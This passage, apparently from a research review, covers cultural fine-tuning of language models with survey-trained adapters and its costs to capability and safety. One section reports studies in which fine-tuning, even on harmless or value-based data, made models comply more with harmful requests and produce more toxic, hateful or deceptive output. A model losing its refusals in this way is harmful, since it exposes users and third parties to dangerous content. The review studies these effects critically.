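| United States, exact match | 36.7% | 27.7% |
| United States, with partial credit | 63.1% | 52.8% |

With partial credit, AceGPT gained 1.5 points for Egypt and lost 10.3 for the United States. The Egyptian gain came from the Arabic prompts. With English prompts, the score for Egypt fell by almost two points. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the model lost some of its knowledge about Americans.

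Their scoring slightly exaggerates the trade-off between fitting Egyptians and fitting Americans. They left out cases where an Egyptian and a matching American had given the same answer, so a model that gives both personas the same reply can match at most one of them. This can't fully explain the loss, though, because the sum of the two exact-match scores fell from 61.2 to 57.4. AceGPT's training also wasn't aimed at survey answers, so the loss may be a general effect of moving a mostly English model toward Arabic.

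### Training on five Americans

Czolgowski and Iyasele looked for side effects like these. They built personas from country, sex, age group and education, and kept the 63 that had at least ten real respondents (23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American). Each model answered the question about the importance of God 100 times per persona. They chose this question because the three countries differ so much on it. The average answer is 2.8 in China, where 52 percent of people chose 1, and 6.7 in the United States, where 39 percent chose 10. Slovakia's average is 6.4.

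None of the three models fitted its home country best. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 7 for almost everyone. Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model, fitted Chinese personas worst, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.436 after division, because it gave them 7s and 8s as well. Bielik 11B fitted China best (0.173), then Slovakia (0.249) and the United States (0.288). Bielik's result for China is partly luck, because a model that bunches its answers more easily matches people who do the same.

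Czolgowski and Iyasele then picked the five personas that each model fitted worst. They ranked personas by the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, to avoid choosing small groups that only looked bad by chance. Bielik's five were all American, four men and a woman under 65. Qwen's were all Chinese men. The researchers trained one LoRA adapter per model on each of these personas' most common answers to more than 200 other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion, and then asked all 63 personas about God again.

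The table gives the average percentage change in distance, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Personas | Bielik 11B, trained on five Americans | Qwen3 4B, trained on five Chinese men |
|---|---|---|
| The five in training | −16.8% (all 5 improved) | +13.9% (4 got worse) |
| Other Americans | +6.3% (6 of 12 improved) | −13.5% (15 of 17 improved) |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% (20 of 23 got worse) | +27.6% (16 of 18 got worse) |
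| Slovaks | −10.4% (20 of 23 improved) | +1.6% (9 of 23 improved) |

After training, Bielik's five worst personas were all Chinese and aged 50 or older, and none of the original five remained on the list. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled, to 0.439. Across all 58 personas outside the training set, gains and losses nearly canceled out and the average change wasn't significant, so a test on the whole group would not have revealed this shift.

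The 50.2 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because Bielik's distance for China started low. Adding the average changes to the starting values gives about 0.250 for China, 0.217 for Slovakia and 0.277 for the United States, so Bielik still fitted its Chinese personas better than its American ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele say that the training redistributed bias instead of removing it. It also added a little, if bias is measured by the average distance over all 63 personas, which rose from 0.232 to about 0.245.

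### Why did the Chinese personas get worse?

Czolgowski and Iyasele infer that Bielik's adapter learned to give higher answers for everyone, which would explain most of the pattern. Bielik had been answering 5 for many Americans, so higher answers moved it closer to the American and Slovak responses and further from the Chinese ones.

Their explanation of the cause is less convincing. They argue that a low-rank change to the attention layers affects all personas indiscriminately. But the correction that LoRA adds to a layer, BAx, depends on the input x, which carries information about the persona, so an adapter can change the answers for Americans without changing those for Chinese people. The narrow training set is the likelier cause. Bielik's adapter was trained only on American examples, so nothing in the loss penalized a change in the Chinese answers. Skobelev and colleagues trained adapters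 of the same rank on 22 countries at once and came close to the human answers.

Qwen's result is stranger, and the paper gives two conflicting accounts of it. According to the results section, Qwen's answers moved up, even further from the Chinese answers. According to the discussion section, the adapter pushed them down toward secular answers, and the model's earlier safety training worked against this. Only the first account fits the numbers, since lower answers would have reduced the distance for Chinese personas. For Chinese men over 65 with a medium education, the distance rose from 0.637 to 0.723, equivalent to answers about 0.8 points higher on the ten-point scale. Higher answers would also explain why the fit for Americans improved.

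So both adapters raised ratings of God's importance, although one was trained on Americans' answers and the other on answers from some of the least religious people in the survey. This undermines the claim that Bielik learned something about American culture from questions on politics and family and transferred it to religion. It may only have learned to stop answering 5. Training Bielik on the Chinese answers would test this. If its rating still rose, American opinions would have had little to do with the improvement.

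Czolgowski and Iyasele acknowledge that the experiment has only one test question, one prompt wording and three countries. They report that the fit worsened more for personas from countries further from the training country, with a correlation of 0.57 for Bielik. Three countries give only three such distances, so the correlation mostly reflects the worse fit for the Chinese personas. The result also depends on the question. If two countries' answers are at opposite ends of a scale, a shift that applies to all personas must improve the fit for one country and worsen it for the other, whereas if the countries agree, the same shift could improve or worsen the fit for both.

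In an older experiment covering more languages, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024, *The Echoes of Multilinguality*) trained mT5-small, a multilingual model with 300 million parameters, on sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian from sources such as the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia. They tested it in 13 languages with 237 fill-in-the-blank versions of World Values Survey questions. Training in one language changed answers in all the others. On average, only 14 percent of the changes were unique to one training language, so most can't reflect values particular to, say, Korean.

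Training on a single language also made the model's answers in the 13 languages more alike. Training on a mix of all four languages, with the same total number of Bible sentences, kept the answers more distinct and gave the closest match to the real pattern of similarities among countries. The answers themselves still matched the survey poorly, but the comparison suggests that varied training data can reduce this loss of differences between languages even without separate adapters.

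### One adapter or many?

Bielik's Chinese personas got worse only because the American adapter was still switched on when they answered. A program can load that adapter for American personas and remove it for all others, which leaves the others' answers unchanged. However, each separate adapter learns from only one culture's data. Training a joint adapter on all the data helps where cultures have something in common, but may hurt where their answers conflict, especially if nothing in the prompt indicates whose answer to give.

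Several teams have compared training one model or adapter on all cultures together with training a separate one for each, with mixed results. CultureLLM's joint model gained about half as much as its separate ones, but when Adilazuarda and colleagues retested the method on an instruction-tuned Llama, the joint adapter did much better. The joint adapter also did better in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), a competition entry that had to choose answers in Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala. *CoCoA* found a small advantage for separate adapters when the prompt supplied a cultural context and a larger one when it didn't.

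| Experiment | Score | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM, GPT-3.5 | Gain in F1 | 8.1 points | about 4 points |
| Retest on Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | 27.98 | 34.57 |
| *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* | Accuracy | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| *CoCoA*, with cultural context | Bias (lower is better) | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| *CoCoA*, without context | Bias (50 is balanced) | 50.3 | 56.2 |

In the competition entry, sharing across languages raised accuracy from 0.687 to 0.715 for Indonesian and from 0.834 to 0.890 for Sinhala, and lowered it by only 0.003 for Chinese. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* suggests that knowledge transferred between the languages. Practice at answering in one language may also have helped in the others, since the training targets contained only the final answer labels.

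In *CoCoA*, the untrained model scored 43.4 on prompts without context, which means it leaned one way, and the joint adapter made it lean about as far the other way. Sharing one adapter does not explain all of this shift, because the separate adapters reached 50.3 only with a training setting tuned for each language and scored 53.5 with the joint adapter's default setting. Interference between cultures might explain the remaining 2.7 points, but *CoCoA* does not test this.

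*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that adding other cultures' data to a training set did not always improve results, and took this as confirmation that cultures interfere with each other. That conclusion is too strong, because data that is merely irrelevant wouldn't help either. But the paper's system, CultureManager, did better than single-culture and joint training on most tasks. It manages cultures separately and also generates training data for each task.

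These results don't favor either design in general. A joint adapter is easier to run and seems a reasonable default if every prompt will make the culture clear. The case for separate adapters is strongest when a team wants to change the model's answers for one country and guarantee that its answers for other countries don't change.

### A shared pool of adapters

A third design lets cultures share some adapters and not others. In *CUMA* (short for "Cultural Mixture of Adapters"), Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight adapters together with a router, a small network that decides which of them to use.

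Take a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand. A separate embedding model, which stays frozen, turns this description into a list of 1,024 numbers. Inside the language model, each word or word fragment of the text also has a list of numbers at every layer, called its hidden state. The router joins the two lists and computes a score for each of the eight adapters. It keeps the two highest scores, ignores the other six adapters, and converts the two scores into weights that add up to 1. If adapter 3 scores 2.0 and adapter 6 scores 1.0, for example, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the two corrections to its usual output:

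h′ = Wh + 0.73 B₃A₃h + 0.27 B₆A₆h

Here h is the hidden state and W is the frozen original matrix. Because the scores depend on both the text and the person, the model may use different adapters for two people answering the same question, or for one person answering different questions. The router and the adapters are trained together, without anyone assigning countries to adapters. An extra loss term discourages the router from sending everything to the same few adapters.

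Sun and colleagues tested CUMA on WorldValuesBench, a collection of individual World Values Survey answers with a persona for each respondent. They used 500,000 of these answers and kept one in eleven for testing. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then Wasserstein distance.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.4% / 0.397 | 31.7% / 0.385 |
| Persona prompt only | 37.1% / 0.311 | 34.9% / 0.286 |
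| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 34.3% / 0.254 | 40.1% / 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25% / 0.221 | 45.5% / 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA (adapters chosen by text alone) | 46.5% / 0.235 | 45.4% / 0.279 |
| CUMA, adapters of rank 8 | 48.9% / 0.190 | 49.0% / 0.198 |
| CUMA, adapters of rank 64 | 50.46% / 0.187 | 50.6% / 0.188 |

CUMA's eight rank-8 adapters have as many parameters in total as one rank-64 adapter, so size doesn't explain its lead over the single adapter. But the single adapter did suspiciously badly on Llama, where it was less accurate than a persona prompt even after training on hundreds of thousands of examples. The paper lists one learning rate per model, which controls the size of each training step, and the rate for Llama is a fortieth of the one Czolgowski and Iyasele used for their adapters. If the single adapter also used that lower rate, it may have barely trained. Full fine-tuning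 is a fairer comparison, and CUMA beat it by about five points on both models.

Some of that lead comes from using the persona to choose adapters. When Sun and colleagues removed the persona from Qwen's router but left it in the prompt, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 47.1 percent. Restricting each answer to some of the adapters mattered less. When all eight contributed to every answer, accuracy was still 48.1 percent, above full fine-tuning, and the distance was about the same as with full fine-tuning. They did not try one adapter per country, so their results can't show whether a router is better than keeping countries separate.

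CUMA also did well at open-ended replies. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4o rated CUMA's answers above the untrained Qwen's 78.2 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 68.5 percent for full fine-tuning. That training also used GPT-4o's ratings as the reward, so these scores partly measure how well each method learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

### What did the router learn?

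When Sun and colleagues plotted 65 countries by the adapters used for each, African-Islamic countries were close together, as were Confucian ones, much as on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The researchers say the router produced these groups without supervision, but the frozen embedding model contributed to the grouping because it already places descriptions of similar countries near each other.

They also report that different demographic groups shared 76.4 percent of their adapters on arithmetic problems but only 18.2 percent on survey questions. Sharing adapters for arithmetic makes sense. But the low figure for survey questions is no evidence of a meaningful division by culture, because two groups that each picked two of the eight adapters at random would share, on average, 25 percent of their picks, or 18 percent of all the adapters either group used.

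To test CUMA on unseen groups, Sun and colleagues divided the countries into nine cultural clusters and removed some combinations of traits, such as age, gender and education, from the training data. Average accuracy on the missing combinations was 48.1 percent, compared with 50.2 percent when the model had trained on them. This is a good result, but the test covered new kinds of people in familiar countries. Sun and colleagues describe it as generalization to unseen cultures, but testing that would require removing whole countries, as Ramezani and Xu did.

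Five other methods lost between 7.7 and 14.5 points in the same test, and one of them, P-Tuning v2, ended up at 30.5 percent, below the untrained model. These results are hard to explain, because even a model that had learned only the most common answer to each question should lose very little when tested on a new combination of age and education. Until someone repeats the comparison, CUMA's small loss is more believable than its large advantage over the other methods.

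### Must a single model average its cultures?

Sun and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why models without a router do worse, a problem they call "mean collapse". Suppose half of all people give answers around 2 on some scale and the other half answer around 9, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If a model can only represent opinion as one bell curve, the best fit is centered on 5.5, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The curve peaks at 5.5, but people are only about 0.4 percent as likely to give that answer as to answer 2.

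The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on assuming a single bell curve. A language model gives each option its own probability, so it can put half on 2 and half on 9, and cross-entropy training favors this split. It can also use the persona to answer 2 for one group and 9 for the other. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary Llama has to average the answers of different cultures. Interference during training could still make the right answers hard to learn, but experiments would have to test that.

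The theorem also assumes that cultures differ from each other far more than people within them do. Specifically, the squared distance between two cultures' averages, divided by the variance within them, must be much larger than the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation. The paper does not measure this ratio. Czolgowski and Iyasele's figures for the question about God allow a rough check in one dimension. The Chinese and American averages are 3.9 apart, and the standard deviations are about 2.5 and 3.4. The ratio is therefore about 1.7, which is not much larger than 1, even though the question was picked for its large differences between countries.

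"Mean collapse" is nearly the opposite of the consensus collapse that Ziaei found, though the two are easily confused. In mean collapse, a model spreads its probability too widely because it doesn't favor any one culture's view, while in consensus collapse it puts almost all its probability on one answer. Sharpening the answers would therefore help with mean collapse but make consensus collapse worse.

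Sun and colleagues' evidence for mean collapse is that single adapters had an average entropy of about 1.38, compared with 1.17 for CUMA. They treat lower entropy as an improvement, but the population in the earlier worked example has an entropy of 1.28, so a model that copied it perfectly would look more collapsed than CUMA by this measure. Without the entropy of the real respondents' answers, we can't tell which model is closer to them. CUMA's lower Wasserstein distance is much better evidence that its answer distributions improved.

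### Who picks the adapter?

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) trained eleven adapters for Llama 2 13B, each on the answers of one group, such as Germans, conservatives, women or teenagers. The answers came from Reddit forums like AskAGerman, where anyone can ask a question but only members of the group should answer. Users of the OpinionGPT website type a question, choose a category such as nationality, and see the answers from that category's adapters side by side.

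They had first trained all the weights of a smaller Llama and used the prompt to select the group. Separate adapters on the larger model kept the groups further apart. However, they judged this by reading the outputs, and they had changed the model's size at the same time.

Even separate adapters did not keep the groups completely apart. For a question about stricter gun laws, the adapter for women generated an answer in the voice of an Australian with children. Each adapter had its own weights, so the mixing came from the data, because a woman who posts on Reddit also has a country, an age and political views. Haller and colleagues add that "Americans" here means Americans who post on one particular forum. They left combinations such as "conservative Germans" to a later version.

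In other systems, a program has to make the choice. *CoCoA*'s separate adapters work only if the program can identify which language setting a prompt belongs to. CUMA's standard profile includes age, gender, country, education, religion, ethnicity and employment. Many users would refuse to give a chatbot all of that. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be missing or wrong, and suggest that future systems could infer them. Inferring a user's religion to decide which values to show them seems intrusive, even when the inference is correct.

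The language of the prompt is a less intrusive but unreliable clue to the user's culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that Egyptians may write in English online. A wrong guess can also do harm, as it did when Chinese personas had to use Bielik's American adapter.

Choenni and colleagues warn against assigning one set of values to a whole country, particularly one with many immigrants. With one adapter per country, a Berliner with Turkish parents has to count as either German or Turkish, even if she fits neither category. CUMA accepts any description and can blend two adapters, so it will always produce an answer for her. Nobody has tested whether such answers resemble what people with mixed backgrounds think, and there is no reason to expect their views to lie halfway between those of their parents and their neighbors.

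An adapter can also be unhelpful to someone who belongs to the group it was trained for but disagrees with the majority. About one Egyptian in six disagreed that men make better political leaders than women. An adapter trained on the most common Egyptian answer would give the majority's opinion to an Egyptian woman who disagrees with it. She could ask for the adapter to be turned off only if she knew it was there.

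## What does cultural training cost in general capability and safety?

People will also ask a culturally trained model to check math homework, and a few will ask it for help with a crime. Training on survey answers can change how the model responds to both kinds of request, although neither appears in the training data.

The simplest way cultural training can harm a model's other abilities is forgetting. A training step that makes "strongly agree" more likely may also change weights that matter for algebra, and the training loss doesn't measure that damage. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

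Training can also change how a model answers without removing any knowledge. Every CultureLLM example ends in a short choice such as "disagree", so the model may learn to answer everything in a word or two. That would make it worse at arithmetic problems, which language models solve more reliably when they write out the steps. Reinforcement learning can train a model to give short answers more directly. In *ACE-Align* (2026), which trains models on survey answers, the comparison methods based on reinforcement learning give no reward for a reply without a valid option number, so the reward depends on the format as well as the opinion.

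A trained model may also give answers that a grading program can't read. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions, but after training it responds to 60 of them with a story. If the other 40 questions are typical, it gets 28 right. A model that always picks an option but has forgotten most of what it knew could also get 28. A clearer prompt might get the first model to pick options, but it wouldn't restore what the second has forgotten.

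### Scores before and after training

Most published tests show little change. CultureLLM (Li et al.) compared its fine-tuned models with the original GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks. CulturePark (Li et al.) used only BIG-Bench Hard. Both papers report no loss on most benchmarks and suggest that cultural data may improve reasoning, but they give the results only as charts. They used 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, so a difference of up to about three points between two models could be due to chance.

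*CulFiT* (2025) trained models on roughly 45,000 questions and answers about cultures, in 24 languages, with written critiques of weaker answers. *CultureVLM* (2025) trained models that also take images as input. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters to express values such as honesty or creativity, without using data about countries.

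The table also includes MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and a harder version called MMLU-Pro. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag test common sense, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | GPT-3.5 | BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K | Chart only | No loss on most |
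| CulturePark | GPT-3.5 | BIG-Bench Hard | Chart only | No loss on most |
| CultureSPA | Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 67.61 | 67.69 |
| CultureSPA | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 79.30 | 77.94 |
| CultureSPA | Llama 3 8B | IFEval | 67.84 | 69.13 |
| *CulFiT* | Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| *CulFiT* | Llama 3.1 | HellaSwag | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| *CulFiT* | Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| *CulFiT* | Qwen2.5 | CommonsenseQA | 80.3 | 80.6 |
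| *CulFiT* | Qwen2.5 | HellaSwag | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| *CulFiT* | Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| *CultureVLM* | Vision-language models | ScienceQA, TextVQA | Chart only | Little change |
| Survey answers, Adilazuarda and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base | MMLU (F1) | 35.05 | 33.57 |
| The same answers, translated | Llama 3.1 8B, base | MMLU (F1) | 35.05 | 33.62 |
| Survey answers, Adilazuarda and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | MMLU (F1) | 45.38 | 42.78 |
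| The same answers, translated | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | MMLU (F1) | 45.38 | 41.61 |
| Single values, Arora and colleagues | Eight models | MMLU | – | Change of −0.01 to 0 |
| Single values, Arora and colleagues | Eight models | GSM8K | – | Change of −0.03 to +0.05 |
| Single values, Arora and colleagues | Eight models | TruthfulQA | – | Change of −5.63 to +4.21 |

CultureSPA's small loss in math may be real, because training on two other versions of its data also lowered the GSM8K score by about one point. Arora and colleagues say that value training left MMLU and GSM8K scores virtually unaffected, but they seem to report the changes as fractions of 1. If so, the largest changes on GSM8K were a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 5.

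*CulFiT* trained its models on full written answers, so their improvement is consistent with the idea that short targets are part of the problem. It also tested them on 150 culture-related MMLU questions. Llama 3.1's score rose by only 0.5 points in English, but by 10.5 points when the same questions were asked in 14 other languages. The model probably already knew many of the answers and became better at giving them in those languages.

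### Did the models forget, or just fail to answer?

The clearest losses appear in Adilazuarda and colleagues' MMLU results for their cultural adapters. They write that survey training improved the instruction-tuned Llama, but their figures show a loss of 2.6 points. Only the Bengali and Greek adapters scored higher than the model without cultural training, both by less than one point.

Scores for the base model's adapters ranged from 19.74 for Turkish to 48.67 for Bengali. The Bengali adapter beat the base model alone by more than 13 points, but fifty answers from Bangladesh can't have added enough chemistry knowledge to explain that gain. The training must have made the adapter better at expressing knowledge already in the model, and it may have made the Turkish adapter worse at this.

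In another comparison, the researchers translated the survey data into each culture's language. Translation should not have affected the English results, yet the two English adapters for the instruction-tuned model scored 42.81 and 49.18. Something other than language caused this difference of more than six points, so an average loss of 2.6 points is hard to interpret.

The untrained score is also suspiciously low. The slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 67.61 on MMLU in CultureSPA's test, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 45.38 here, even though all its answers were valid. Different scoring explains some of this, but valid answers can also be uninformed. A model that always answers A on a balanced four-option test gives only valid answers, yet it is right 25 percent of the time and has a macro F1 of 10.

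Scores dropped much more when the training data contained no survey questions. The table gives MMLU scores for the instruction-tuned models. It has no scores for Gemma and Qwen without cultural training, so it can't show whether the training raised or lowered their scores overall.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.38 | – | – |
| Survey | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
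| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| NormAd | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| Survey + NormAd | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Gemma scored 8 on MMLU after training only on NormAd's stories about manners because most of its answers were invalid, not because it had lost knowledge. The share of invalid answers was 82.7 percent for Gemma, 72.3 percent for Llama and 10.1 percent for Qwen. None of the models gave invalid answers after training on any mixture that included the survey.

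The layout of the training text probably explains the difference. NormAd examples have headings for a country, its background, a rule of thumb, a story and an explanation, while the Wikipedia examples are plain descriptions. An adapter trained only on these may respond to an exam question with more prose. Adding survey examples makes it follow a question with a short answer again.

Dividing each score by the share of valid answers gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge the models retained. Gemma's 8.07 becomes about 47, close to its score after survey training. Llama's 19.63 becomes about 71, higher than any Llama adapter scored with all its answers valid, so its valid answers may have been mainly to easier questions. After this crude adjustment, there is little evidence of forgetting. One reason for caution is that a caption in the paper describes the NormAd-only rates as "purposely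 inflated" without explaining the phrase.

Scores for Llama and Gemma rose when stories and encyclopedia articles were added to the survey data. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that these texts offset the damage that survey data does to factual knowledge, but material on etiquette and cultural history is unlikely to have restored knowledge of physics. More varied practice at reading and answering is a likelier reason for the rise. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt would be a useful test, because if the scores recovered, the knowledge had not been lost.

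### Harmless data can make a model less safe

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can become less likely to do so after further training, even on harmless data. According to research cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. After *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on math problems, movie reviews or computer code, attempts to get harmful output from them succeeded more often.

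If fine-tuning on movie reviews can reduce safety, a drop in safety after cultural training might have nothing to do with the cultural content. CultureLLM, CulturePark, CultureSPA and CulFiT tested general ability but not refusals. The best available evidence comes from a study of personal values that also trained models on unrelated material.

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 154 versions of Llama 2 7B, each to match its own profile of ratings for Schwartz's ten basic values. They took 140 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey. The other 14 were extreme, such as valuing only power. They trained each model to write arguments that fit its profile, and then to predict how much someone with that profile would agree with statements about values.

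The researchers then had the models complete two sets of sentence openings, one that tended to elicit toxic text and one that mentioned disfavored groups of people.

| Llama 2 7B | Probability of toxic text | Negative completions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
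| Trained to summarize dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Given values in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on values | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Training on values nearly doubled the probability of toxic text, while describing the values in a prompt hardly changed it. The result for groups is less specific to value training, because every kind of training made completions more negative, and training on dialogue summarization had a worse effect than training on values.

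Toxic training data doesn't explain the increase. An automatic classifier rated only five of the more than 8,000 training arguments as more likely than not to be toxic. But the value-trained models, unlike the others, had also learned to argue about contentious issues. Training a model on the same arguments with the value profiles shuffled would show whether the values themselves mattered.

Choi and colleagues measured how each value's rating was related to harmful responses in 25 categories. Models that rated hedonism highly produced more sexual content and more advice on physical harm. A high rating for power was associated with more hate speech but less deception and physical violence. The researchers connect these patterns to psychological studies of people with similar values.

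Some of the explanations seem to have been devised after the results were known. Deception was most strongly linked to universalism, the value of tolerance and concern for everyone, which is not what one would predict. With ten values and 25 categories, there are 250 possible relationships, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance.

To reduce a given risk, they propose prompting the model to disregard the value linked to it. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the value-trained models' responses from 1 to 5.

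| Category and value to disregard | No extra prompt | Prompt to be safe | Prompt to disregard the value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content, self-direction | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception, universalism | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning, universalism | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

The prompt helped a good deal, but the responses were still far from harmless. Choi and colleagues did not test a prompt that told the models to disregard an unrelated value, so any instruction to hold something back might have worked. On three newer models without value training (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), simply asking for safety worked better than asking the model to disregard a value in seven of nine comparisons. A developer would also have to know in advance which value to suppress for each request.

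The original Llama 2 scored 4.31, 3.51 and 3.94 in the same three categories, so the value-trained models were already slightly less harmful without an added prompt. Their higher toxicity when completing sentences evidently did not extend to these direct requests.

Arora and colleagues found that the effect on refusals depends on the target value. Models refused harmful requests more often when the value was empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often when it was violence or deception. Creativity reduced refusals even more. But in this test the prompt also told each model to express its target value. Training alone raised the share of replies expressing that value only from about 3 percent to about 4 percent in the instruction-tuned models, so the prompt may have caused most of the change in refusals.

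Training on any of the values made models more validating and more likely to express empathy. This could also matter for cultural training, because a model that warmly agrees with whatever it assumes the user values could be mistaken for a culturally sensitive one.

Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they produced harmful text. The two measures agreed less for smaller models, possibly because their replies were less coherent. If a survey-trained model answered "2. Agree" to a request for malware, it would count as unsafe because it didn't refuse, but safe because it wrote nothing harmful. Neither result would be much help in predicting what the model would do if someone got it to write at length.

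### What limits the damage?

A team can always remove an adapter, but the model's other abilities can still suffer while it is in use. Adilazuarda and colleagues used adapters that changed only two kinds of matrices in each layer, and Gemma's MMLU score still ended up at 8. Choi and colleagues also used adapters.

Smaller adapters may do less damage to general capability. Arora and colleagues used rank 4, while Adilazuarda and colleagues used rank 64, and Arora's models had a negligible drop in MMLU scores. But their instruction-tuned models had learned very little from the training, so they were unlikely to forget much.

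A higher β in DPO also discourages a model from drifting from its original behavior. When Arora and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.9, the share of replies expressing fairness fell from 82 to 39 percent in models trained for that value, even when the prompt asked for fairness. Raising β to protect other abilities will probably weaken the intended change too.

Mixing data has the strongest support. Adding survey questions to NormAd raised Llama's MMLU score from 19.63 to 50.43 and Gemma's from 8.07 to 55.19. This protects the ability to answer in the expected form but may not protect refusals. Mixing in dangerous requests paired with good refusals would be the natural way to protect those. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. No one seems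 to have tried these methods on survey training.

The evidence for shorter training is weaker. CultureLLM got worse with too many generated examples, but that result concerns only its cultural scores. When CultureSPA was trained on four times its usual data, its instruction-following score fell from 69.13 to 66.54, just below the untrained model's 67.84, but its MMLU and math scores rose slightly.

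### What should a model say when the majority view is harmful?

These protections depend on everyone agreeing which behavior to preserve. Cultural training sometimes aims to change answers that a safety team would want to keep. CultureLLM's Arabic model, for example, learns to agree strongly that men make better political leaders. If a woman in Amman asks it whether she should run for parliament, its training might lead it to discourage her.

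Li and colleagues favor direct answers because they consider GPT-3.5's neutral replies of little use when cultures differ. They also say they respect all opinions. They are partly right, because a model that lectures Jordanians about their views is imposing someone else's. But the model can respect the woman's culture without siding with the majority against her.

Others would limit which values a model expresses. Arora and colleagues included violence and deception to study their effects, but discourage anyone from training models to express them. Choi and colleagues would keep a person's values but suppress them where they raise a particular risk. It is hard to decide who should set these limits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that safety standards vary across cultures and that they tested only in English. A rule against encouraging violence would probably find wide support, since even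 Kenya's average answer on wife-beating was much nearer "never" than "always", but a rule that a model must never favor men as leaders would contradict the views of most Egyptian respondents.

Much of the conflict disappears if the model describes an opinion instead of adopting it. It can tell the woman in Amman that many voters prefer male candidates, which she may need to know, and still help her plan a campaign. This kind of accuracy matters even more in simulated surveys, because researchers who study discrimination can't use respondents that never express discriminatory views.

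Training data could distinguish between knowing what Jordanians think and agreeing with them. Ramezani and Xu's training sentences attribute each view to a person in a named country, but CultureLLM pairs the claim with "strongly agree" without saying whose view it is, which doesn't make that distinction.

A model can't moderate content just by describing a culture's views, because it has to leave each post up or take it down. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with insulting a minority, the more closely a filter matches their judgment, the less it will protect that minority. A platform can use the survey to estimate how users will react, but it still has to decide whom its rules should protect.

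## Does training do better than prompting, examples or retrieval?

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting, and a team can switch to a newer model as soon as one appears. Training has to produce clearly better answers to justify giving up these advantages. Several other methods also aim for cultural alignment without fine-tuning, and each requires different things from the team.

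| Method | Survey data while answering? | Access to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | No | No |
| Survey answers in the prompt, as examples or personas | Yes | No |
| Retrieving summaries of similar respondents | Yes | No |
| Soft prompt | No, but training needs the country's scores | Yes |
| Activation steering | Only in the most effective version, but setup needs country averages | Yes |
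| Fine-tuning | No, but training needs survey answers or other cultural text | Yes, or a company that offers training as a service |

### Naming the country

Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models their 101 questions in 13 settings, each pairing a country with an interview language, such as Egypt with Arabic or Kenya with English. The table gives the average distance from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of questions that each model answered when asked to predict.

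| Model | No country in the prompt | Answer as a person from there | Predict such a person's answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.270 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.291 | 0.293 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.283 | 96.3% |

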